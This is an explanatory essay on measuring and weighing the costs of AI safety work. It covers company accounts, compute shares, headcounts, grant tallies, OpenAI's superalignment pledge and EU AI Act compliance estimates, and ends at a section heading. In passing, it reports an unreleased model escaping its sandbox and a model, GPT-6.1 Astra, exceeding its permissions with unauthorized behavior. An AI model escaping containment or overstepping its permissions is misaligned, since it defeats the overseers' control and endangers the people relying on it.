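# Can the Costs of AI Safety Work Be Credibly Weighed Against Its Benefits?

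## The question, the kinds of cost, and what makes an estimate credible

AI safety work is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident, misuse or loss of human control. Companies, governments and charities pay for this work, which includes outside audits, tests before a model's release, monitoring afterwards, and research into training methods. Some of it also makes products less useful or delays them. Economists have long weighed costs of this sort against benefits when governments write health, safety and environmental rules, and some now try to do the same for AI. Both sides are hard to measure, because companies publish little about what safety costs them and the largest hoped-for benefit is the absence of a catastrophe.

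On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company still had to balance that persistence against unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped a planned October launch altogether, so even the length of the delay was unclear.

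OpenAI's accounts would not show what the decision cost. The company spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures that Stan relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). The main items were about $19 billion for research and development and nearly $6 billion for sales, marketing and other costs, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). Neither item lists safety separately. If OpenAI reports 2026 in the same way, the wages of the people who rework Astra will be included in the research and development total. The accounts will omit the subscriptions that the company did not sell in October, because accountants record only transactions that took place. They will also omit any harm that an unready model would have done.

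### What counts as safety work

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety work. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. By this definition, work on algorithmic bias, privacy and misinformation is as much safety research as work on AI-assisted terrorism. They also find that many researchers who would accept this definition if asked use a narrower one in practice, reserving the term for catastrophic risks from future systems.

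Engineers' use of "safety" varies just as much. *AEGIS* (2024), a paper on filtering what chatbots and their users write, lists alignment, security, fairness, robustness and privacy among the parts of safety, then uses the word for content safety alone. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) defines safety as reducing potentially harmful outputs and defines fairness separately. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for organisations, puts reliability, content filtering, human moderators and independent audits under one safety heading. A company with a popular chatbot may well employ more moderators than alignment researchers. If so, a broader definition of safety could double its safety budget without changing anyone's work.

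Security is hard to classify because guarding a model's files against theft protects both the public from misuse and the company from its rivals. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model and gave both security and alignment (making models act in line with human intentions) as reasons.

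A definition of AI safety work limited to preventing serious harm from accident, misuse or loss of control includes security against misuse, and reliability work wherever a failure could hurt someone. It excludes moderation of merely offensive content and most fairness work, but includes fixing a biased system that denies people medical care. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call this line arbitrary, and it may be as a guide to which harms matter. It is still useful for costing, because the costs and benefits being compared must come from the same activity. An estimate that includes moderators' pay in the costs, for example, can't fairly count only a lower risk of catastrophe as the benefit.

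### Direct, indirect and opportunity cost

A direct cost is money, staff time or computing power spent on safety work itself. For Astra, that means the testers' wages and the computing power for further training. Compliance costs are the direct costs an organisation takes on only because a law requires them. A company that already tests its models thoroughly pays little extra when a law makes testing compulsory.

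Indirect costs are losses that safety work causes elsewhere, such as a later release or a model that refuses harmless requests. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 and barred internet access for that training when it resumed in October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Such a restriction may cost little to impose and still slow research. AI researchers use the terms "alignment tax" and "safety tax" for the performance, speed or money given up to make a model behave safely.

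Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of resources or time. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment in which engineers test it). Such a switch can leave a company's spending unchanged, but its opportunity cost is the progress that the same people and machines would have made on the next model.

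Analysts can easily count opportunity cost twice. If a researcher earns $500,000 because product work elsewhere would pay as much, the salary already measures the opportunity cost, and an analyst who adds the value of the missing product work counts it again. The salary or invoice understates what the company gave up only when the company cannot quickly buy more of the resource, which can happen with advanced chips.

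Astra raises a further difficulty. A model that exceeds its permissions is both dangerous and a bad product for any business that gives it a password. Fixing this behavior is a joint cost, because the same work makes the model safer and easier to sell. An accountant could assign all, half or none of that cost to safety, and no fact about the company would prove the choice wrong.

### The company's cost and society's cost

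A private cost falls on whoever makes the decision, which here is the company. The social cost is the total cost to everyone, including the company. The two can differ a great deal. Suppose a customer tires of waiting for Astra and pays a rival $1,000 for a model nearly as good. OpenAI loses $1,000 of revenue and the rival gains it, so society is worse off only to the extent that the rival's model serves the customer less well or costs more to run.

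If a regulator fines a company $10 million, the company loses that money and the treasury gains it. Economists call such a payment a transfer, because it moves money without using up labor or materials. The real resource cost of the fine is the time of the lawyers and inspectors. Transfers can also occur between private parties. Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines* (2023) gives the example of a US rule whose "benefits" were higher wages that employers paid to employees.

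*Regulatory Impact Analysis*, guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies analyse their rules, asks agencies to tabulate transfers separately from costs and benefits. Counting them together gives misleading results, because one party's gain cancels another's loss and only the expense of administration remains. The legal scholar Eric Posner, quoted in Lienke's *Justifying Redistributive Regulations* (2023), wrote that "all transfer regulations fail cost-benefit analysis".

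The private cost of a harm is usually smaller than its social cost, because a company can lose no more than it owns and the rest of the damage falls on other people. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the same filing has little on the risks to everyone else, which is roughly what one would expect of a document written for people buying shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, but that duty does not quantify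 those interests.

Competition widens the gap. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, whose work Gilson (2026) describes, compares the position of AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. Each company reasons that slowing down alone would barely change the danger, so it may as well stay in the race. A company can therefore weigh its own costs and benefits correctly and still reject safety work that would be worth the money to society.

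### Baselines, discounting and the price of a risk

Every cost or benefit of a safety measure is a difference between the world with the measure and the world without it. Economists call the world without it the baseline. Nobody can observe the baseline, so the analyst has to construct it, and people disagree about how. OMB's manual for regulatory analysis, *Circular No. A-4* (2023), has a chapter on baselines, and Whittington's comments on the draft, *Specifying the Baseline in Benefit Cost Analysis*, are entirely about them.

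An example with invented numbers shows how much the estimate can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose Astra would bring in $50 million a week more than GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had launched earlier that September, and it comes out ten weeks late. The delay costs $500 million in revenue if it is measured from the October date. But a model that exceeds its instructions might have needed six weeks of repairs for commercial reasons alone, in which case safety accounts for four weeks, or $200 million. And if OpenAI would otherwise have launched in October and withdrawn the model after a public failure, the delay may have saved it money.

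Discounting converts sums that fall in different years into a single present value. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. OMB has asked agencies for results at both 3% and 7%, and the 2023 revision of its manual used 2% after inflation, according to the policy reference site PolicyRisk. Avoiding $1 billion of harm thirty years from now is worth $552 million today at 2%, $412 million at 3%, and $131 million at 7%. A high rate therefore weakens the case for safety work whose costs fall now and whose benefits come decades later. The rate matters much less to someone who expects the danger within five years.

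When the harm is death, regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death. The US government generally uses about that figure. Removing a 1% chance of one person's death is then worth 1% of that, or $100,000. Jones starts from this calculation when he values protection against AI risk. As Gilson points out, US output per person is only around $86,000 a year. This calls for some caution, because what people pay to avoid tiny risks may be a poor guide to what they would, or could, pay to avoid large ones.

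### Three ways to compare

Cost-benefit analysis expresses everything in money and subtracts the costs from the benefits, so it is weakest where effects can't be priced. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the draft and final versions of OMB's manual and found that OMB had cut a statement that relying on a "materially incomplete" monetary analysis could mislead, but kept a milder warning that such an analysis may summarise net benefits inadequately. The problem is acute for AI because an averted disaster has no obvious price. An analyst who includes only what is easy to price, such as engineers' wages, will find that safety work is nearly all cost.

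Cost-effectiveness analysis does not convert the benefit into money. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, for example, measures safety by the percentage of a model's outputs that are unsafe. If a $2 million filter lowers that percentage from 3 to 1, each percentage point of reduction costs $1 million. A company can use this figure to choose between two filters, but not to decide whether either is worth buying.

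In a break-even analysis, the analyst starts from a known cost and calculates how large the benefit must be to cover it. A $50 million testing program breaks even if it avoids five expected deaths, valued at $10 million each, or if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by half a percentage point. The analyst must still judge whether the program does either, but judging whether a benefit exceeds a threshold is often easier than estimating its size.

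### Five tests of an estimate

A figure deserves trust to the extent that it passes five tests, whichever method produced it. Four have counterparts in OMB's 2023 draft manual, which has chapters on scope, baseline, uncertainty and reproducibility. The other, checking the figure against what happened, matters especially for AI because so many of the figures are forecasts.

1. A stated boundary. The author says which activities and which losses count. Even audited accounts depend on this: OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was about $39 billion, as 财联社 reported, or $8 billion without a revaluation of investors' stakes and other items that involved no cash.
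2. A stated baseline. The author describes what would have happened otherwise. A company that presents its whole testing budget as the cost of a new law has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that it would have tested nothing if the law had not passed.
3. A method others can repeat. An outsider with the same data should arrive at about the same number. If a company announces that a fifth of its research budget goes to safety, outsiders need to know how it divided the time of people who also worked on the product.
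4. A range that reflects the uncertain inputs. For catastrophic risk these include the size of the danger, how soon it might arrive, and the effectiveness of spending, which is how much a given amount of safety spending lowers the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for such inputs. A narrow range is no achievement if the analyst got it by holding the most doubtful input fixed.
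5. A way to check the figure afterwards. Anyone with the invoices can compare a forecast of audit fees with what the auditors charged. A claim that some program cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% is much harder to check, because a year without catastrophe is by far the likeliest outcome in both cases. The usual substitute is to measure something nearby, such as how often models break rules in tests, and to argue that the two move together.

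How well an estimate must do on these tests depends on the decision. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue for more public spending while admitting that their estimates for AI are the most speculative they use. They write that the estimates "need not be perfectly accurate", because it often suffices that a risk exceeds some low value. Jones also says that he cannot name the right sum, only that it is far above present spending. Both arguments support higher spending without settling the amount. A finance minister who accepts them still has to put a figure in the budget, and an estimate that spans a factor of a hundred is little help. Companies face the same problem. If OpenAI's directors knew only that holding back Astra would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, they could tell that a company spending $34 billion a year would survive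 it, but not whether a fifth week of testing was worth the money.

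## How much is spent on safety research

Anthropic does not seem to list safety research separately in the accounts it published on October 26, 2026, which cover tens of billions of dollars of spending. The accounts are in the registration statement (S-1) for its stock market listing. Research ought to be the easiest safety cost to look up, because companies record what they pay for staff and machines, and a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish its accounts.

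### What company accounts contain

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing put this spending at $18.808 billion for the first nine months, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Over the same nine months, Anthropic had revenue of $33.242 billion and an operating loss of $1.260 billion, so its operating costs were about $34.5 billion. Computing power and infrastructure made up a little over half of those costs, and the remaining $15.7 billion paid for staff and everything else.

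Neither EconoTimes nor Sacra gives a figure for safety spending, and both treat compute and infrastructure as a single expense. Sacra adds that this expense covers more than serving customers. Anthropic also runs its computing power as nearly one shared pool. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes what the company calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which jobs run on which chips across several cloud providers. The same chip can answer customers' questions at one time and run safety experiments at another, and the cloud provider's bill will look the same either way.

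Anthropic may not have wanted to separate the two. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) accuses the company of "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". The company would have had a reason to do so, since some investors regard safety spending as lost profit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti complains that these disclosures describe effort rather than results, though spending figures would at least measure effort.

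OpenAI's accounts for 2025 have the same gap, since they include safety research in the $19 billion for research and development (R&D) without listing it separately. Close to half of the company's total costs went to Microsoft, which supplies its computing power and also owns part of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Those payments covered computing regardless of what OpenAI used it for. Outsiders also can't work out safety spending from the models that OpenAI releases. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research, and would include most safety research.

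The research group Epoch AI has also broken down the total spending of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for R&D | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
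| Other | included under staff | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese figures come from the documents that both companies published when they listed their shares in January 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports of the company's own projections and calls its estimates "somewhat speculative", but they have proved fairly accurate. Epoch AI assumed revenue of $4.5 billion, and the S-1 reports $4.585 billion. It estimated computing costs at $6.8 billion for the year, and the amended S-1 reports $4.381 billion for the first nine months. The estimate therefore implies $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is plausible after about $2 billion in the third.

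This is a decent estimate of what AI companies buy, but it can't show how much they spend on safety research, because chips and salaries are inputs to every kind of research.

### Anthropic's figure of 6%

The closest thing to a direct figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its computing power for AI R&D between July 13 and 20, 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things that AI developers should measure and publish, one of which is how they allocate computing power. Economists need this kind of figure to model how a company divides computing power between safety, capability and customers.

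Converting this to dollars requires assuming that the July week was typical and that R&D still took about 60% of Anthropic's computing, as it did in the 2025 breakdown. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Under those assumptions, safety research used about $360 million of computing power in the quarter, or roughly $1.4 billion a year. The quarterly figure would be $240 million if the R&D share were 40%, and $470 million if it were 80%. These figures exclude salaries.

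The assumption about the week is the weaker one. AI companies use computing power in bursts, and a large training run can start or finish within days. If safety work uses 6 out of 100 units of computing power and a new training run adds 50 units, the safety share falls from 6% to 4% even though nobody has cut safety work. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down together. It also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements from inside the company, which could eventually replace the figure from one week in July with a series of independently checked measurements.

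### Counting people

Most estimates of safety spending use a proxy because there is no budget line to consult, and the simplest proxy is the number of staff. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate of staffing at the main AI companies. She concluded that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", and that spending on them seems negligible compared with spending on more powerful systems.

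Headcounts leave out much of the money spent on safety research because they don't measure computing costs. Employing 300 people at $1 million each per year would cost $300 million a year, less than the central estimate above for three months of safety computing at Anthropic alone. Headcounts were a better guide to spending when salaries were the main cost of research.

Estimates also depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) and that only about 16 remained. He counted people concerned with long-term risks and left out those who filter harmful content or guard the company's systems. A year later, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the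 whole field, including charities and universities, had about 600 technical researchers and 500 other staff.

Counting safety staff by job title misses some safety work and includes some unrelated work. An engineer who spends one day a week testing whether a model obeys its instructions will usually not be counted, though five such engineers do as much safety work as one full-time researcher. A manager with "safety" in her title may be counted even if she spends the whole week removing spam.

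### Counting publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates how much of AI companies' published research is about safety. The author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A language model, Gemini Flash 3, used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

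Anthropic's share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The author was surprised, and concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mainly from its output around 2023.

This is weak evidence about spending, largely for reasons the author concedes. Anthropic may have kept its safety research at the same level while its product teams began to publish more. Blog posts and indexed papers are also different units, since a company chooses its posts with more care than it adds papers to an index. The samples are small too. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so a single post can shift the yearly share by about 17 percentage points. Classifying by title makes this worse, because a post with a 51% probability counts in full and one with 49% doesn't count.

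Publication counts also don't reflect cost, since a philosophical essay and an experiment on thousands of chips each count as one. Companies have reasons to publish safety findings, which help everyone and make the company look responsible, and to keep capability findings from their rivals. If they act on those reasons, the safety share of publications will exceed the safety share of spending. Still, counting publications takes little work and anyone can repeat it, which isn't true of the headcounts.

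### What became of OpenAI's 20%

Companies sometimes promise safety research a share of their computing power in advance. OpenAI made the best-known such promise in July 2023, when it set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, a problem it called superalignment. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over four years.

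The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, though many people remember it as a fifth of all the company's computing power. OpenAI's spending on computing has since grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If its capacity grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 capacity would be 0.7% of its capacity three years later. OpenAI also left open whether the team would get equal amounts each year or most of it at the end, so for a long time nobody outside the company could have told whether it was behind.

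Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people who knew the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, that the company had never given the team the computing power it promised and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that same month, days after Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving, and Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Outsiders learned about the shortage only because people left the company and talked about it.

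The episode is good evidence that pledges are not a reliable measure of spending. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI spent little on safety, because the pledged 20% was for one team working on one problem, and other groups at the company were testing models for dangerous abilities and training them to refuse harmful requests.

### Adding up grants

Charities and governments publish their grants, so outsiders can add them up, as McAleese did in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, first published in 2023. He estimated that Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, which probably made it the largest charitable funder in the field.

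Such tallies have a clear method, and anyone can check them against the funders' databases. Their main fault is double counting. If a large funder gives $2 million to a smaller fund, which passes the money to researchers, a careless tally counts both grants and reports $4 million. Joint programs can also be counted twice. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025 with money or computing power from several partners, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, so part of what looks like government spending is also company spending. Tallies can also misstate annual spending, because a three-year grant usually appears in full in the year it is awarded.

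Grant tallies omit research that companies pay for themselves and most of what universities spend from their own funds. The person counting decides whether to include public evaluators, which spend their budgets largely on testing. The tallies measure charitable support for safety research fairly well but are a poor guide to total spending.

### A ratio without a source

People discussing AI safety online often repeat that the world spends $0.1 billion on safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, a ratio of 1 to 2,000. No original calculation for these figures can be found. The safety figure is close to the total in a tally of charitable grants from about 2023. The capabilities figure is similar to what the largest technology companies were investing each year in buildings and equipment at about that time.

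If that is where the numbers came from, they shouldn't be compared as a ratio. The safety figure would leave out companies' spending on their own safety research, while the capability figure would include data centers that mostly serve customers. By the estimate above, Anthropic alone now uses more than $100 million of computing power on safety research in a single month. Anthropic's own figure of 6% implies a ratio of about 1 to 16 between safety and the rest of its R&D computing.

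That ratio is for one company in one week, and Anthropic probably devotes more to safety than most of its rivals do. But the two figures also measure different things, and the gap between 1 to 16 and 1 to 2,000 is far too large to be random error.

### Joint costs

Even a company that disclosed all its spending would have to divide its joint costs. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company does its safety and interpretability research in-house because such work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". Three methods of dividing the cost give quite different answers.

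Suppose a research project costs $100 million and makes a model both safer and more useful. The product work alone would cost $80 million and the safety work alone $60 million, so doing them together costs $40 million less than doing them separately. Methods for dividing the project's cost between safety and product work differ in how they split that saving.

| Method | Cost of safety | Cost of product | Sum |
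|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone: what each part would cost by itself | $60 million | $80 million | $140 million |
| Incremental: what each part adds to the other | $20 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| Shapley average | $40 million | $60 million | $100 million |

The stand-alone method assigns all of the saving to the product. Safety costs $60 million, the amount it would have cost if nobody had wanted the product. The incremental method assigns all of the saving to safety. The company would have spent $80 million on the product anyway, so safety adds only $100 million − $80 million = $20 million.

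The third method, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages the cost of safety over every order in which the company could have added the parts. Safety costs $60 million if it comes first and $20 million if it comes second, so the average is ½ × 60 + ½ × 20 = $40 million. The same calculation gives $60 million for the product, and the two shares add up to what the company spent. The stand-alone costs add up to more than that and the incremental costs to less, as the table's last column shows.

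The right cost figure depends on the decision. A company that will build the product anyway and is deciding whether to add the safety part should compare the benefits of safety with $20 million. A government that wants the safety research for its own laboratory and has no product to sell should compare them with $60 million. The Shapley average suits a published budget that has to add up, but neither decision depends on it.

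A company can also choose a figure to suit its audience. It could truthfully tell regulators that it devotes 60% of the project to safety and tell investors that safety adds 20%.

Training from human feedback is the best-known real case. People pick the better of two answers from a model, engineers train a second model to predict these choices, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017 as safety research, to teach a system goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an ordinary model over a hundred times larger. Every serious chatbot company would now use a method like this for commercial reasons alone.

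The incremental cost of safety in this training has therefore fallen considerably. In 2017 there was no product to which some of the cost could be assigned, so nearly all of it counted as safety spending. Today the incremental cost is mainly that of the extra comparisons that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. An outsider could estimate that part in some cases. Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that they had collected judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks, so the cost of the harmlessness tasks would be a fair first guess. It would leave out the engineers and computing power that served both.

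Interpretability research is done more for safety than for commercial benefit. Researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out how it arrives at its answers, partly in the hope of detecting a model that deceives its users. The work has some commercial value, since an engineer who understands a fault can fix it faster. But if a company would pay only $10 million for that benefit and spends $100 million on the research, the incremental cost of safety is $90 million. The safety share of the spending will shrink if interpretability becomes an ordinary tool for repairing products, as training from human feedback did. The total counted as "safety research" could then fall from one year to the next even if the researchers were doing the same work.

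### The proposal for one third

These difficulties matter most when someone proposes to require a certain share of spending on safety, or to judge companies by the share they spend. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. They pointed out that only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

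Spending a third of R&D resources on "safety and ethical use" would be a very large change. For OpenAI, it would have meant about $6.3 billion of the $19 billion it spent on R&D in 2025. Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of its R&D computing from 6% to 33%, more than fivefold, although safety's share of its staff may already be higher. These comparisons are inexact because "safety and ethical use" covers more than preventing serious harm, so work on bias and privacy would also count towards the third.

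There is a reasonable case for a rule of this form, because it is simple to state and the spending it requires grows with the industry. If all the leading companies followed it, none would fall behind its rivals by doing so, and the fear of falling behind is the usual excuse for spending less. The choice of a third has less support. Bengio and his co-authors offer it as a level comparable to spending on capabilities, and do not derive it from any estimate of what the money would achieve. A third could be too little if the danger is great and research reduces it, or wasteful if there aren't enough good projects to fund.

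A share can also rise in more than one way. A company that spends 6 units on safety and 94 on everything else can reach one third by raising safety to 47 units, or by cutting everything else to 12 without any new safety research. Some supporters of the rule would welcome the second outcome, but it is a slowdown, with quite different costs. The cheapest route is to relabel existing work. If a company's entire R&D budget consisted of projects like the $100 million one above, it could keep every researcher on the same work and still go from failing the rule, at 20% on incremental cost, to passing it, at 40% on the Shapley average.

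Auditors of such a rule would first have to agree on definitions of safety and R&D and on a method for dividing joint costs. They would then need records of what each payment was for, as well as its amount. Researchers would have to label each computing job with its purpose when they submit it, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the reasons for millions of jobs a year later. Staff who do both safety and other work would have to record how much time they spend on each. The accounts would have to cover at least a full year so that a single training run, or a quiet week between runs, could not skew the result.

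Measuring safety spending also requires an internal price for computing power. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed most of the fall in its profit margin in the third quarter of 2026 to about $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing. The company could raise the safety share of its spending by charging those hours to safety, or lower it by charging them to products, without changing the research. Using an average price per chip-hour for all work would prevent this.

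Tax authorities face a milder version of the problem when companies claim research tax credits, and they handle it by requiring records and checking some of them. An auditor of safety spending could similarly draw a random sample of jobs, have two reviewers classify each one without seeing the company's label, and publish how much the safety share changes when the reviewers disagree with the company or with each other.

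## What it costs to comply with AI rules

Governments often have to estimate what a rule will cost before they adopt it, so far more detail is published about compliance costs than about companies' spending on safety research. But nearly all the figures for AI are forecasts, and many cover duties that no company has yet had to carry out. The largest body of work deals with the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets credit. Developers of these systems must document and test them, check their training data, and make sure people can oversee them.

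### The standard cost model

European governments usually make such estimates with the standard cost model, which began in the Netherlands as a way to measure paperwork. The analyst lists everything the rule obliges a firm to do, then prices the hours and outside fees that each task would take at a normally efficient firm. Next, the analyst subtracts whatever firms would do without the rule, known as business as usual, and multiplies what is left by the number of systems the rule covers:

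total cost = *N* × *s* × *c* × (1 − *b*)

Here *N* is the number of AI systems, *s* is the share of them that the rule covers, *c* is the cost of full compliance for one system, and *b* is the fraction of that cost that firms would pay anyway.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to apply this model to its planned AI law. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimates the cost of complying with five requirements the Commission had outlined the year before. The researchers adapted German government tables of how long typical tasks take and valued each hour at €32, the average wage in the EU's information and communication sector.

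| Requirement | Hours of staff time | Extra staff, services and software | Total per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86.3 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37.2 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113.3 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27.0 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79.2 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343.0 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

For human oversight, Renda and colleagues assumed that a firm would need a tenth of a data scientist's time (€6,400 a year), €500 of software, and 27 hours to hire people, upgrade software and train staff. They admitted that nobody yet knew what kind of oversight the law would accept.

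### What the 17% is a share of

The total of €29,277 is 17% of €170,000, the price Renda and colleagues assumed for a typical custom-built AI system. The much-quoted 17% is therefore a share of one such system's development cost, at a firm that does none of the compliance work until the law requires it.

To apply the percentage to the whole market, they assumed that compliance costs rise in proportion to price, so a €340,000 system costs twice as much to make compliant as a €170,000 one. Their own table makes this doubtful, because it includes the cost of reading the law, which a firm has to do only once, however expensive its software is. If the compliance cost stayed at €29,277, it would be less than 2% of the price of a €1.7 million system and nearly six times the price of a €5,000 one, the bottom of their range for custom systems.

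Several other choices make the figure too low. Experts at a workshop for the study objected that AI specialists earn much more than €32 an hour. Doubling the rate for all staff would raise the total to about €53,000, or 31% of the price. Renda and colleagues also left out the cost of launching a product late and the cost of legal advice, for which they found fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour. They counted each system's costs only in the year a firm develops it, although a part-time data officer has to be paid every year. If a firm paid the €12,800 for extra staff every year for five years, the total would be about €80,000.

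A developer must also show that a high-risk system meets the rules before selling it. Renda and colleagues put the cost of an assessment by an outside body at €23,000, another 13.5% of the system's price. The outside body's fee makes up €18,200 of that, but many developers will avoid it because the final law lets developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves.

Many firms already test their software and keep records, which lowers the estimated cost of complying. Renda and colleagues had no direct measure of how much of this work firms do, so they used each industry's reliance on data as a stand-in. They assumed that the IT industry would already bear half of the cost and the transport industry about 6%, and that other industries would gradually catch up with IT. On average, these assumptions removed 9% of the cost in 2020 and 36% in 2025, when the cost per system would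 be €18,629, or 11% of the system's price. The maximum of one half and the speed of catching up are both guesses.

In the impact assessment published with the draft law in April 2021, the Commission estimated the developer's cost for the same €170,000 system even lower, at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Haataja and Bryson noted in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act* that this assessment leaves out some of the costs in the supporting study.

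### Quality management systems

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which consists of written procedures for designing, checking and correcting products, and the staff and audits that keep those procedures in use. Renda and colleagues took their figures from Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, who described a firm of 100 people launching one medical device. Building the system from scratch and getting the product assessed would cost €193,000 to €330,050. The firm would then pay €71,400 a year, mostly for one full-time employee. A firm that only had to upgrade an existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 at the start.

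Most of the initial cost is fixed. Only €13,000 to €37,500 is specific to each product, so a firm with ten high-risk products would pay about €31,000 to €67,000 for each. A start-up with one product pays the full amount, which is a good reason to think the act favors large companies.

The Commission left the cost of setting up a quality management system out of its estimate. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) quotes Commission staff as saying that most companies making AI systems already had one, so including the cost would be "misleading". An EU official told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that a firm without any such system would be a "truly exceptional case". That may be true of medical device makers, which need these systems to sell anything, but it is less convincing for a start-up that sells hiring software. The Commission's own contractors wrote that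 small firms are less likely to have one.

### The dispute over €31 billion

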